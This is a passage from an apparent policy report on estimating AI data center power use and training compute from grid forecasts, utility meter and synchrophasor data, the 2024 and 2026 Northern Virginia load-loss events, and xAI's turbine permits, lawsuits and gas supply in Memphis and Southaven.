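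After AEP Ohio introduced a data center tariff in 2025 that required customers to commit money to their requests, its pipeline of requests reportedly fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, a drop of about 57%. WIRAB's report describes an unnamed Midwestern utility whose forecast fell by more than half after a similar tariff. That utility may well be AEP Ohio, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence.

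PJM's forecast changed much less. Utility Dive reported that PJM had cut its forecast of the AEP zone's 2031 peak by 3.7 GW, or 10.4%. The difference is partly because the zone includes AEP's utilities in other states, and partly because the forecast never included the whole pipeline. In its submission for 2026, AEP had already cut its non-firm projects to less than half of the requests it was receiving, and PJM accepted that figure without halving it again.

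Some of the 17 GW that left the pipeline may have been real projects whose developers went to a utility with easier terms or decided to generate their own power. The remaining 13 GW gives an overseer a shorter and more credible list of possible sites, but the overseer may also need to track the projects that left elsewhere.

Dominion has adopted similar terms in Virginia. According to *Large Loads 201* (Peluso, Sherwood and colleagues), customers with loads of 25 MW or more must pay for at least 85% of their contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and 60% for generation. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, notes that the way utilities make money complicates these efforts. Utilities generally earn a return on what they build, which gives them a reason to welcome high forecasts.

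### Utility papers and local transmission plans

Each utility that asks for an adjustment must explain it in writing, and PJM's *Load Forecast Development Process* web page links to these explanations. In Dominion's paper, Blackwell (2026), who directs its data center business, describes a forecast based on customer meter data going back to 2013. Dominion models its seven largest or fastest-growing data center customers individually and pools the other 45 or so. It adds these eight forecasts to get a high scenario, models the whole industry at once to get a low one, and sends PJM the average. The paper does not name the seven customers or give their individual demand.

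The paper does give the capacity under contract in July 2025, by stage:

| Contract | What the customer has committed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter | Control of the site, a site plan and a $250,000 deposit | 30.1 GW |
| Construction letter | Repayment of Dominion's costs if it cancels; deposits for equipment with long lead times | 7.1 GW |
| Electric service agreement | Contracted capacity, with collateral, before Dominion sets a meter | 9.8 GW |

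Only the construction letters and service agreements count as firm. Together they cover 16.9 GW, slightly more than the 16.6 GW of demand that Dominion forecasts for 2046, and PJM treated the company's whole forecast as firm. But the contracts are for capacity, and customers seldom use all of it. At PJM's standard 70%, demand would be about 11.8 GW, so the later years of the forecast probably depend on contracts that customers haven't signed yet.

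The gap is even larger for sites already under service agreements. Dominion's data centers drew 4 GW at the 2025 peak, about 41% of the 9.8 GW those agreements covered, partly because new sites take years to fill. An overseer who estimated computing capacity from the agreements alone would have assumed nearly 2.5 times the power actually in use.

Local transmission plans give more detail about individual sites. When a data center needs a new line or substation, the utility usually lists the work in PJM's regional plan as a supplemental project, meaning one built for a local need. The entry sometimes includes the name of the substation or delivery point, which can locate the data center to within a few miles even when the utility leaves out the customer's name.

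The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 37 Ohio transmission projects in these plans that were approved in 2024 and that it attributes to data centers. They cost about $1.3 billion in total. For each project, it lists the project number, the load in megawatts, the cost and the page of the plan. In northern Ohio the loads range from 5 to 220 MW. Two entries elsewhere in the state are for 720 MW each, which could be two campuses or two pieces of work for the same one. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the delivery points in the plan with deeds and zoning files. PJM should find this easier from the 2027 forecast on, because it asks utilities on its new form to link each data center to its transmission projects.

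### The November 2026 proposal and the 50 MW register

On November 16, 2026, PJM filed a proposal with FERC to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC approves it, PJM would have a reason to collect the size, location and timing of each large load during the connection process, well before the load appears in a forecast. PJM already publishes its queue of proposed power plants project by project. A similar list of large loads would be the most useful public record of planned data centers in the region, but combining the studies does not by itself require PJM to publish one.

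FERC has also reportedly approved a register of large loads. Utilities must enter customers using 50 MW or more, and the requirement applies in PJM, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a December 4 report by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The article cites the legal news site JD Supra for related federal plans, but it gives no date or case number for FERC's decision and does not specify who may read the register.

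The 50 MW threshold would cover sites that Texas's 75 MW rule misses. PJM and the reporting utilities would presumably have access to the entries, and FERC, as PJM's regulator, could probably request them. State AI offices and the public would have access only if FERC's order or PJM's rules provide for it. If PJM treats the register like its forecast data, the public will see totals by zone, and PJM will withhold any total that comes from a single customer.

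## Northern Virginia: meters, control-room data and synchrophasors in the load losses of 2024 and 2026

PJM's forecast combines dozens of data centers into one figure for the Dominion zone. Utilities also record these sites' power use at much shorter intervals, and engineers relied on such records after two disturbances in Northern Virginia. Both times, data centers suddenly stopped drawing grid power because of settings in their own equipment.

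### July 10, 2024

NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes the first event. At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within milliseconds and then tried to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so every attempt caused another short circuit. Nearby customers experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds and cutting the voltage to between 25 and 40% of normal.

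The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers that had switched themselves to backup power. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. NERC's review gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of eastern North America, but PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* places the event in the Dominion zone.

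Data centers protect their servers with uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly when the grid voltage drops. According to NERC, how the load returns to the grid depends on the type of supply. Battery systems usually return it soon after the voltage recovers. Rotary systems use a flywheel to carry the load until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

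Some data centers also count voltage dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them. In the 2024 event, the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. Roughly 1,260 MW of load then dropped off and did not return for hours. NERC concluded that most of the loss occurred because the line's reconnection attempts triggered the data centers' counters.

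### July 22, 2026

The second event was more than twice as large. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented PJM's findings alongside preliminary ones from Dominion. A wire had pulled free of its metal sleeve on a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. As in 2024, the automatic switches worked as designed and repeatedly tried to reconnect a damaged line. Dominion's log gives this sequence:

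| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 7:56:25 | One end reconnects and disconnects |
| 7:56:30 | The other end reconnects and disconnects |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
| 7:57:25 to 7:57:30 | Each end makes a last attempt and then stays disconnected |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves the grid |

When a large load leaves the grid, less power flows through the lines and the voltage rises. PJM Inside Lines attributes the loss of the 1,099 MW to high voltage after the first group of data centers left. Dominion lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and PJM told power plants to produce less. The data centers returned within 30 minutes.

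Wharton says the likely cause was poor ride-through, which is a site's ability to stay connected during a voltage or frequency disturbance. Nearby sites went through about four dips in the 21 seconds before the first big loss, enough to set off the counters that NERC described in 2024. The counters are therefore a plausible explanation, but neither PJM nor Dominion has confirmed it in these findings. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposed requirements in November.

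### Finding the sites that dropped

NERC learned the cause of the 2024 losses by talking to data center owners. Its review does not name the facilities that dropped or explain how engineers identified them, and Wharton's presentation does not explain how they were identified in 2026. Dominion traced the 2026 losses to two clusters of data centers, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, whose highest recorded loads are about 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW. PJM's approximate total of 3,800 MW is about 59% of those two peaks combined.

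With the right instruments, a utility could fairly easily list the sites that switched themselves to backup. It would compare the power flowing to each data center just before and just after the fault, then check its switch records to rule out customers that its own equipment had disconnected. If a data center's load fell from 90 MW to 5 MW while its supply line stayed live, the site almost certainly switched itself to backup. The owner would still have to explain which setting caused the switch.

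Dominion found that one data center fed current back into the short circuit during three of the reconnection attempts. It must therefore have had measurements detailed enough to link this current to a single customer, though it did not name the customer publicly.

The records from 2026 also disagree with one another. The two losses in Dominion's log add up to 4,069 MW, but Dominion's total for the zone fell by only 3,869 MW. PJM's regional total fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Small differences are unsurprising, since demand elsewhere was also changing and some data centers may have come back between the two losses. The timing is harder to explain, because PJM's reading of 96,205 MW is from 7:56:45, when only the first 2,970 MW had been lost according to Dominion's log. The other 1,099 MW does not appear in the log until 55 seconds later. At least one set of readings was probably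 delayed or had the wrong times, which would also make it harder to match a loss to a particular site.

People outside the power companies could detect the event but not its source. In an opinion piece, Owens says the company Ting Labs recorded a rise in frequency and voltage effects across the Eastern Interconnection with its own sensors. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz), reached 60.047 Hz in 2024 and 60.092 Hz in 2026. Scaling down from those figures, disconnecting a single 100 MW data center would raise the frequency by only 0.002 to 0.003 Hz, which is probably too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The frequency is also nearly the same everywhere on the grid, so measuring it would reveal little about the data center's location.

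Data center operators' own logs may not help much. A commentary in POWER points out that trouble on the grid does not appear as a problem in a data center's event log, because the backup system worked and the servers kept running.

### Four instruments

Utilities measure a large customer with up to four kinds of instrument. The table gives typical figures, which vary between utilities.

| Instrument | What it measures | How often | Where it sits | Who has the data | How long they keep it |
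|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meter | Energy delivered | A total every 15 to 60 minutes | Where the utility delivers power to the customer | Utility and customer | Usually years |
| SCADA | Power, voltage and switch positions | Every 2 to 10 seconds | Substations, sometimes the customer's connection | Utility, often the grid operator | Often years, sometimes with readings thinned out |
| Synchrophasor | Size and timing of the voltage and current waves | 30 or 60 times a second | Mainly large transmission substations | Utility, often the grid operator | Weeks to years |
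| Fault recorder | The detailed shape of the waves | About 1,000 times a second or more, usually for a few seconds | Selected substations and some customer sites | Utility or customer | Sometimes only days, unless someone saves the file |

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) sends readings to control rooms. The readings can arrive a few seconds apart and at slightly different times from different substations. Operators use them to watch the grid as a whole, and this timing is usually good enough for that.

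A synchrophasor comes from a device that uses satellite time to stamp each measurement. Engineers can therefore compare readings from places hundreds of miles apart at the same instant. If the device measures the current on a data center's supply line as well as the voltage, they can calculate the site's power. For a balanced three-phase supply, the formula is:

P = √3 × V × I × cos φ

V is the voltage between two of the three phases, I is the current in each phase, and φ is the angle between the voltage and current waves. If φ is zero, a site using 100 MW at 230 kV draws about 251 amps, and the same site using 60 MW draws about 151. A device that measures only the substation's voltage can detect a disturbance but can't measure how much power a particular customer uses.

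Fault recorders store the most detail, but they usually save it only after a trigger such as a sudden fall in voltage. Engineers need that detail to study dips as short as those of July 2024. A control room that takes a reading every four seconds has less than a 2% chance of catching a 66-millisecond dip. Synchrophasors taken 30 times a second give one or two readings during the dip, and a fault recorder taking 960 samples a second gives about 63.

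### A load that changes every five seconds

Suppose a training run makes a data center alternate between 100 MW and 60 MW, spending five seconds at each level.

| Instrument | Readings |
|---|---|
| Revenue meter, every 15 minutes | 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) per interval, equivalent to a steady 80 MW |
| SCADA, every 10 seconds | Always 100 MW or always 60 MW, depending on when the readings start |
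| SCADA, every 4 seconds | A repeating sequence such as 100, 100, 60, 100, 60 MW |
| Synchrophasor, 30 times a second | About 150 readings near 100 MW, then about 150 near 60 MW |

The revenue meter gives the correct amount of energy but doesn't show the swings. SCADA data can be misleading. If the readings are exactly ten seconds apart, they all fall at the same point in the cycle, so their average is 25% too high or too low. If the interval is really 10.1 seconds, the readings drift slowly through the cycle, giving 50 at 100 MW followed by 50 at 60 MW. An analyst might conclude that someone was starting and stopping a job about every eight minutes.

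Such an error would carry through to an estimate of computing. With H100-class chips and the starting assumptions used earlier, a site averaging 80 MW needs about 72 days to perform 10^26 operations. An overseer who trusted the ten-second readings would calculate either 58 or 97 days. The slow meter is better for this estimate, which depends more on total energy than on the second-by-second pattern.

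The synchrophasor would show the pattern clearly, and an overseer could measure how long each power level lasts and how quickly the site moves between levels. A fault recorder would add little, because most triggers respond to faults and it might not save any data unless the utility had set it to trigger on changes in power.

### What the readings can establish about one facility

A revenue meter that serves one data center is strong evidence that the site exists and is operating. The highest demand on record gives a minimum for the site's capacity, but not a maximum. A campus that has never drawn more than 200 MW could still have equipment for 300 MW.

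Monthly bills show growth well. If peak demand rises from 100 to 150 MW over a summer and stays there, the operator has probably brought more servers into use. Hot weather can also raise demand by making the cooling equipment work harder, so it's safer to compare the same month in different years. SCADA gives nearly the same information and can show the day new equipment started up, which an overseer could compare with the schedule in the interconnection agreement.

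Utilization is harder to estimate. The data center in the example uses 80 MW on average, which is 80% of its 100 MW peak. Idle servers and cooling equipment also use electricity, so the chips are not necessarily busy 80% of the time. The power data also doesn't show what share of their peak speed the chips reach.

Fast instruments are most useful for recording sudden changes. ESIG, an organization of power-system engineers, has studied data centers that disconnect during faults and AI training clusters whose power use changes quickly enough to make grid voltage or power oscillate. Regular swings in a site's synchrophasor readings would therefore be a reason to ask whether the site was training a model, but they would not prove it, because other equipment, including the electronics in backup power supplies, can also produce oscillations.

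A site's behavior after a voltage dip also gives information about its backup equipment. If the load disappears for a moment and returns, the site probably has battery supplies. If the load stays off for hours, the site probably has rotary supplies or a counter that staff must reset. Only fast measurements reveal the brief drops, because ten seconds on batteries reduces a 100 MW site's 15-minute meter reading by only about 1%.

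While a site is on backup power, its meter can read close to zero even though its servers are still running. In an event like those in Virginia, this hardly affects an estimate of training. A 100 MW data center that ran on its generators for 30 minutes would use 50 MWh that the meter would not record, about 0.04% of the 139 GWh needed for 10^26 operations in the starting case. The missing energy would matter if the site ran its generators for weeks.

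### When the readings mislead

Some data centers share a substation, and the utility may have fast measurements only for the substation as a whole. If two campuses each alternated between 100 and 60 MW, with one high whenever the other was low, the substation's total would stay at 160 MW. A single large campus can also take power at several points. Looking at only one point would underestimate the campus's size, and adding up the peaks from all of them would overestimate it if the peaks occurred at different times.

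Separate meters for each building would not show each tenant's electricity use, since several tenants may share one building and one bill. The landlord may meter each tenant, but the utility's records don't include those readings.

Batteries can hide the swings of a training run even from the fastest instrument outside the building. In the example, a battery would have to supply 20 MW for five seconds and then recharge at 20 MW for the next five. Ignoring losses, this takes only about 28 kilowatt-hours of storage, less than many electric cars hold. The utility's synchrophasor would then show a steady 80 MW. An operator may install such a battery just to satisfy its utility, so a site with a flat reading may still be training a model.

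On-site generation affects the metered total as well as the pattern. If the data center in the example generated 50 MW of its average 80 MW itself, its revenue meter would understate its energy use by 62%. A utility could correct this with readings from the generators, but it would need permission or a rule entitling it to those readings. A fall in metered demand may also only mean that a site has started using its own turbines.

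### Missing recorders and missing contacts

For many data centers, the fast records do not exist or utilities can't get them. In September 2025, NERC sent utilities and grid operators across North America an alert with questions about large loads. Felter summarizes the answers in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*. Utilities had recorded only limited data on how large loads behave during disturbances. They also generally lacked direct contact with the sites' owners and operators, which made it difficult to obtain technical data or, after a disturbance, to check what had happened.

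The lack of contact matters because NERC relied on conversations with the owners to explain the 2024 event. In March 2025, eight months after the event, NERC (2025) said it still needed to understand how every facility responds to voltage dips. The survey answers suggest that many utilities could not find this out. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) adds that many utilities had no specific procedures for large loads and that many were waiting for another organization, usually their regional grid operator, to act.

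The answers are a less reliable guide to how many sites are affected. RTO Insider reported in March 2026 that utilities had used different definitions of "large load" and "forecast", which made their projections of demand uncertain. A utility that counted only customers above 100 MW might also describe its instruments very differently from one that counted every customer above 20 MW.

Existing rules partly explain the gap. NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements* is a binding standard, but it applies to reliability coordinators, transmission owners and generator owners, not to electricity customers. Transmission owners must identify the points on the high-voltage grid where they need recordings. A recorder at one of these points may accurately capture a voltage dip without providing a separate measurement for a data center a few miles away.

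NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, asks transmission owners to fill this gap by installing recorders at computational loads or getting access to recorders already there. The devices should record continuously at a lower resolution and save high-resolution data when triggered. NERC lets the sampling rate, triggers and storage period vary by facility. Transmission owners should give the recordings to grid planners, reliability coordinators and NERC when those bodies need them to investigate a disturbance.

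The continuous recordings would be more useful for studying AI training, since a normal training run might never set off a trigger. Their usefulness would depend on their resolution and on whether the utility kept them for months or deleted them after a week. The alert gives AI regulators no access to them, and constitutional privacy rules may limit what a government body can demand from a utility.

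Utilities had to report their progress by August 3, 2026, but the alert does not require them to install anything, and they face no penalty for refusing. In one question, NERC asks transmission owners whether they already have the recorders or access to them, plan to get them, or have no such plans. NERC will combine the answers and remove the companies' names before it reports to FERC. FERC could therefore learn how common it is to lack recorders, but not which utilities lack them, let alone which data centers.

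The same alert asks grid planners to collect information that no meter outside a data center can supply, including the share of power that goes to computing equipment, the settings of the backup supplies, and whether the site is for AI training, inference, ordinary computing or cryptocurrency mining. If a site has several uses, planners may ask for the percentage of each. The alert also says planners should treat a conversion, for example from a cryptocurrency mine to an AI training facility, as a change that can require new studies. These details would fill in much of what an overseer can't infer from power readings, but they come from the data center's operator, and the utility would often have no way to check them independently.

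## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: air permits, turbines and gas supply

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and that now belongs to SpaceX, relied on behind-the-meter generation at two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. It installed gas turbines beside the first, Colossus 1, in 2024, and a year later it began building a gas plant for the second, Colossus 2. Turbines pollute the air, so most of what the public knows about them comes from air permits, letters to environmental agencies and a lawsuit.

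Utility records alone would have understated the power supply of Colossus 1. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous compilation of documents from the dispute, the city's utility finished a 50 MW connection by August 1, 2024. Satellite images from June 12 had already shown 16 turbines with a capacity of 105.8 MW. If the connection and all the turbines had run at full capacity, the utility's meter would have recorded only about a third of the site's electricity.

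### The Memphis permit

The Shelby County Health Department regulates air pollution in Memphis. On July 2, 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived, it issued a construction permit for 15 Solar SMT-130 turbines to CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate. The department put the 15 turbines' potential emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form smog, at 87.14 tons a year.

The commonly reported capacity of 247 MW for 15 SMT-130 turbines is correct. The June 2024 images showed two SMT-130s and 14 smaller units of 5.2 MW each, with a combined capacity of 105.8 MW. The smaller units account for 72.8 MW, which leaves 33 MW for the two SMT-130s, or 16.5 MW each. Fifteen SMT-130s therefore have a capacity of 247.5 MW.

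The permit allows the turbines to run around the clock, according to the NAACP, the civil rights organization that appealed it. The Health Department said the turbines would have selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes most of the NOx from the exhaust (Tri-State Defender). Each month the company must total its NOx emissions for the past 12 months, but according to the compilation, it doesn't have to measure them continuously. The permit file therefore describes the equipment well but gives very little information about when the turbines run.

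The Greater Memphis Chamber called the same turbines a "secondary emergency backup power source". The permit does not limit them to emergencies, but an overseer who relied on the Chamber's description might have left all 247 MW out of an estimate of the site's computing.

CTC later asked to convert the construction permit into an operating permit. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reported that the construction permit would expire on January 2, 2027. Under the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* of the request, the number of turbines would fall from 15 to 12, which would cut the permitted capacity to 198 MW.

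### Southaven's temporary turbines

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its gas plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, so a different state agency regulates the plant. Someone who searched only Tennessee's records would find the data center but miss its main power source.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reconstructs the plant's early history from a deed, emails and aerial photographs. MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, bought the property in July 2025. On July 25 an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about plans for temporary turbines, and four days later the department replied that the turbines needed no permit. Construction had begun by August 1. On August 22 MZX applied for a permit for a different, permanent set of turbines.

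| Date | Unpermitted turbines | Capacity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | 18 | 400.5 MW | Emails from xAI's consultants to the regulator |
| December 2025 | 27 | At least 495 MW | Consultants' emails |
| March 3, 2026 | 27 | At least 495 MW | Aerial photographs |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Not stated | Aerial photographs |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | Not stated | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 59, most of them in Southaven | Not stated | Correspondence with regulators |

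The May figure comes from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the July count, which Reuters found in emails between regulators and xAI's representatives. In January the company had acknowledged 27. The sources differ slightly on the first row; according to the NAACP's brief, all 18 turbines were in place by the end of August.

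The number of turbines is a poor guide to capacity unless the turbine models are also known. The first 18 averaged about 22 MW each, but the next nine added 94.5 MW, or 10.5 MW each. The consultants' emails are therefore more useful than the photographs for estimating power. At 495 MW, the plant could supply enough electricity for 10^26 operations in about 12 days, under the starting assumptions used earlier for H100-class chips.

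### The permit for the permanent plant

Mississippi's Permit Board unanimously approved the permanent turbines on March 10, 2026, and MZX received its permit the next day. By then unpermitted turbines had been on the site for more than seven months. State officials had felt some pressure to move quickly. Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with dread* quotes an email in which a permitting official told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that upper management wanted the draft permit ready for public notice by January 15.

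The permit covers 41 turbines, which could emit almost 425 tons of NOx a year. The draft permit listed their capacity as approximately 1,200 MW, according to the NAACP's *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit*. These figures exclude the temporary turbines, which were different machines with mostly weaker pollution controls. An overseer who had only the permit in March 2026 would have expected 1,200 MW at some later date and not known about the 495 MW already there.

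The permanent plant is due to be finished in early 2027 and should then replace the temporary turbines, according to court documents cited in Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Opponents challenged the permit, and the board held a hearing on November 9 and 10, 2026. Ireland reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026) that the board upheld the permit.

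xAI is easier to identify in the air permit records than in the land records. The deed is in MZX Tech's name, but MZX's first permit application listed an xAI employee as the official responsible for the plant, so anyone who opened it could connect the two companies. The application could be harder to find, because the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's public register, *enSearch Online*, appears to list MZX under the industry code for electric services, where a search for data centers would miss it.

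### Counting from the air

Environmental groups used photographs to find turbines that were missing from the permit files. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, arranged flights over Colossus 1. Belanger reported that images showed 24 turbines on the site when Shelby County issued its permit for 15.

Subtracting 15 from 24 understates the number of unpermitted turbines, because xAI had not yet installed every turbine the permit covered. Of the 26 turbines the compilation lists on July 1, 2025, 11 were SMT-130s and 15 were models the permit didn't cover. The NAACP's appeal gave lower figures, with at least 22 turbines in operation and at least 11 of those outside the permit. To compare the turbines on site with the permit, analysts have to identify each model from above.

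An ordinary photograph also can't show whether a turbine is running. In February 2026 the news organization Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and confirmed that turbines were operating (Simon 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). A hot exhaust stack is good evidence that a turbine was on at that moment but much weaker evidence of how much power it was producing, and an overseer would need many flights to estimate how often it ran. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines images with permits and other records to estimate the computing capacity of such sites.

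The best public turbine counts came from emails in which xAI's consultants told the regulator what was on the site. Outsiders obtained the emails because a state agency held them. In Texas, by contrast, Senate Bill 6 exempts customer-specific details in ERCOT's files from the public-records law.

### "Mobile" turbines and the NAACP's lawsuit

The regulators did not require permits because of how they classified the turbines. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) called the Southaven turbines "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because xAI intended to keep each one there for less than 12 months. Shelby County treated the temporary turbines in Memphis as "nonroad engines", a category that normally includes construction equipment. The county's air pollution board dismissed the NAACP's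 appeal by 6 votes to 1 in December 2025. The board accepted xAI's statement that the unpermitted turbines were gone and did not decide whether they had needed permits.

The NAACP argues that the turbines don't meet the federal definition of a nonroad engine, which excludes engines subject to EPA's performance standards for stationary sources. Those standards apply to gas turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour, and even the smallest turbines at Colossus 1 could burn about 60 million Btu an hour. An SMT-130 is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and the Southaven turbines stand on concrete pads with fixed gas and electric lines. In January 2026, EPA wrote in a new rule that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources.

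The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on April 14, 2026, two months after giving notice. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On May 6 it also asked for an injunction to stop the turbines until they had permits.

The US Justice Department tried to end the case. On October 19, Judge Debra M. Brown let the federal government join the suit but rejected its argument that it could dismiss the case on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has this power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). The department cited national security and the military's use of xAI's Grok model (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss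 NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

xAI's own motion to dismiss failed on October 30. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the company said it had relied on the Mississippi regulator's letter. Judge Brown ruled that the letter did not bind the court and that the turbines were not mobile sources. The ruling allows the case to continue, but it does not decide whether xAI broke the law or what penalty it might owe.

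The dispute over whether the turbines are "mobile" matters for oversight because an exempt turbine needs no application, public notice or emission limit. In the first months, the only official records of the Southaven turbines were a short letter and whatever the consultants chose to report.

### Why air records are more public than meter readings

Once a turbine comes under the Clean Air Act, Section 114 lets EPA require its owner or operator to keep records, install monitors, sample emissions and answer questions. The public can see what EPA collects unless the company shows that disclosure would reveal a trade secret. "Emission data" must be public even if it would reveal one.

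EPA's regulations define emission data broadly, to include the amount and frequency of emissions and any information needed to determine them. The definition also includes a description of how the source operates, or at what rate, if that is needed to determine how much it was authorized to emit. A turbine's fuel use or operating hours could therefore become public if EPA needed them to calculate its emissions, but the number of chips in the data center would not, because the calculation doesn't require it.

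For major sources, the Act also makes operating permit applications and monitoring reports public, except for trade secrets, and nothing in the permit itself can be confidential. State and local agencies issue most permits and have their own public-records laws, so how hard it is to get a file varies from place to place.

An AI regulator can download a public air permit like anyone else, but it may need a new legal power to see meter readings, which are normally confidential.

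The regulator could not use Section 114 to demand more, because only EPA has that power. EPA can use it only for the purposes of the Clean Air Act, such as writing standards or finding violations. EPA could therefore ask how much gas a turbine burned last month, but it would have no obvious basis for asking which model xAI had trained with the electricity.

### Potential emissions and actual use

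Permit files mostly describe what a plant could emit. "Potential to emit" is an estimate for a plant running at full capacity all year, unless an enforceable limit restricts it. Actual emissions can be far lower. The potential figures do allow a comparison between the three groups of turbines:

| Turbines | Capacity | Potential NOx, tons a year | Tons per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, 15 permitted | 247.5 MW | 87 | 0.35 |
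| Southaven, 41 permitted | About 1,200 MW | Almost 425 | 0.35 |
| Southaven, 27 temporary | 495 MW | 1,733 | 3.5 |

The two permitted groups have almost the same ratio of emissions to capacity, so an analyst who knew a similar plant's emissions and pollution controls could make a fair estimate of its capacity. Applying the permitted ratio to the temporary turbines would give about 5,000 MW, ten times their true capacity.

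Reports of actual emissions would give a better idea of how much the turbines ran. If the Memphis estimate assumes full-time operation, it covers about 2.17 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, or 0.08 pounds of NOx per MWh. If the company then reported 40 tons of NOx over 12 months, the turbines would have generated about one million MWh at that emission rate, an average of 114 MW. One million MWh is about seven times the energy needed for 10^26 operations in the starting case.

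However, the catalyst might work better than the permit assumes. If the turbines emitted half as much per megawatt-hour, the same 40 tons would imply an average output of 228 MW, nearly their full capacity. An overseer should ask for the fuel records instead, since fuel use depends less on how well the pollution controls work.

Hourly records would be better still. EPA publishes hourly fuel use, emissions and output for many large power plants under its acid rain program. But the program generally covers generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale, so 16.5 MW turbines that power their owner's data center can fall outside it.

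### Following the gas

A gas turbine's heat rate is the fuel energy it needs to produce one kilowatt-hour (kWh). At 10,000 Btu per kWh, the 15 Memphis turbines running at full power would need:

247,000 kW × 24 hours × 10,000 Btu/kWh = 59,280 million Btu a day

Pipeline companies measure gas in dekatherms, each equal to a million Btu. The plant would therefore take about 59,000 dekatherms a day. The 1,200 MW plant in Southaven would take about 288,000 at the same heat rate.

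The same calculation in reverse gives a limit on computing. In the starting case, 10^26 operations use about 139 GWh, which takes 1.39 million dekatherms of gas to generate. The Memphis turbines would burn that much in about 23 days. The limit depends on the heat rate, since a more efficient plant that needed only 7,000 Btu per kWh could produce 353 MW from the same daily flow. The air permit helps determine the heat rate because it lists the turbine models, and manufacturers publish heat rates for them.

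FERC requires interstate gas pipelines to post several kinds of information online:

- the capacity of each point where gas enters or leaves the pipeline, and the quantity scheduled there, updated during the day
- details of individual transport contracts, including the customer's name, the quantity and the delivery point
- a quarterly list of customers with firm contracts and the most gas each can ship in a day

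If a data center's power plant takes gas directly from an interstate pipeline, the pipeline may publicly list the plant's delivery point by name. The scheduled daily quantity would stay near 59,000 dekatherms in both January and July, whereas heating demand falls sharply in summer. Anyone could follow the plant day by day without asking the company or a regulator. Scheduled quantities aren't meter readings, so they can differ somewhat from the gas the plant burns.

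Pipeline postings show much less about a power plant that gets its gas through a local distributor. The pipeline delivers gas for the whole area at a city gate, where the distributor takes over, and posts only the total. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, distributes gas, so the posted total would not separate out the gas used by a power plant on its network.

Suppose a distributor normally takes 80,000 dekatherms on a July day and 300,000 on a January day. A new 247 MW plant would raise the July figure to about 139,000, and an analyst comparing it with earlier summers would probably notice the increase. In January the total would rise to about 359,000, which the analyst might attribute to a cold spell. The analyst would also have to add up the deliveries from every pipeline that supplies the distributor.

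Pipelines that operate within one state can be even harder to track. FERC tried to make the larger ones post their daily flows, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2011 because Congress had left regulation of these pipelines to the states. Gas deliveries to a Texas data center supplied entirely by an intrastate pipeline may therefore not appear in the interstate postings.

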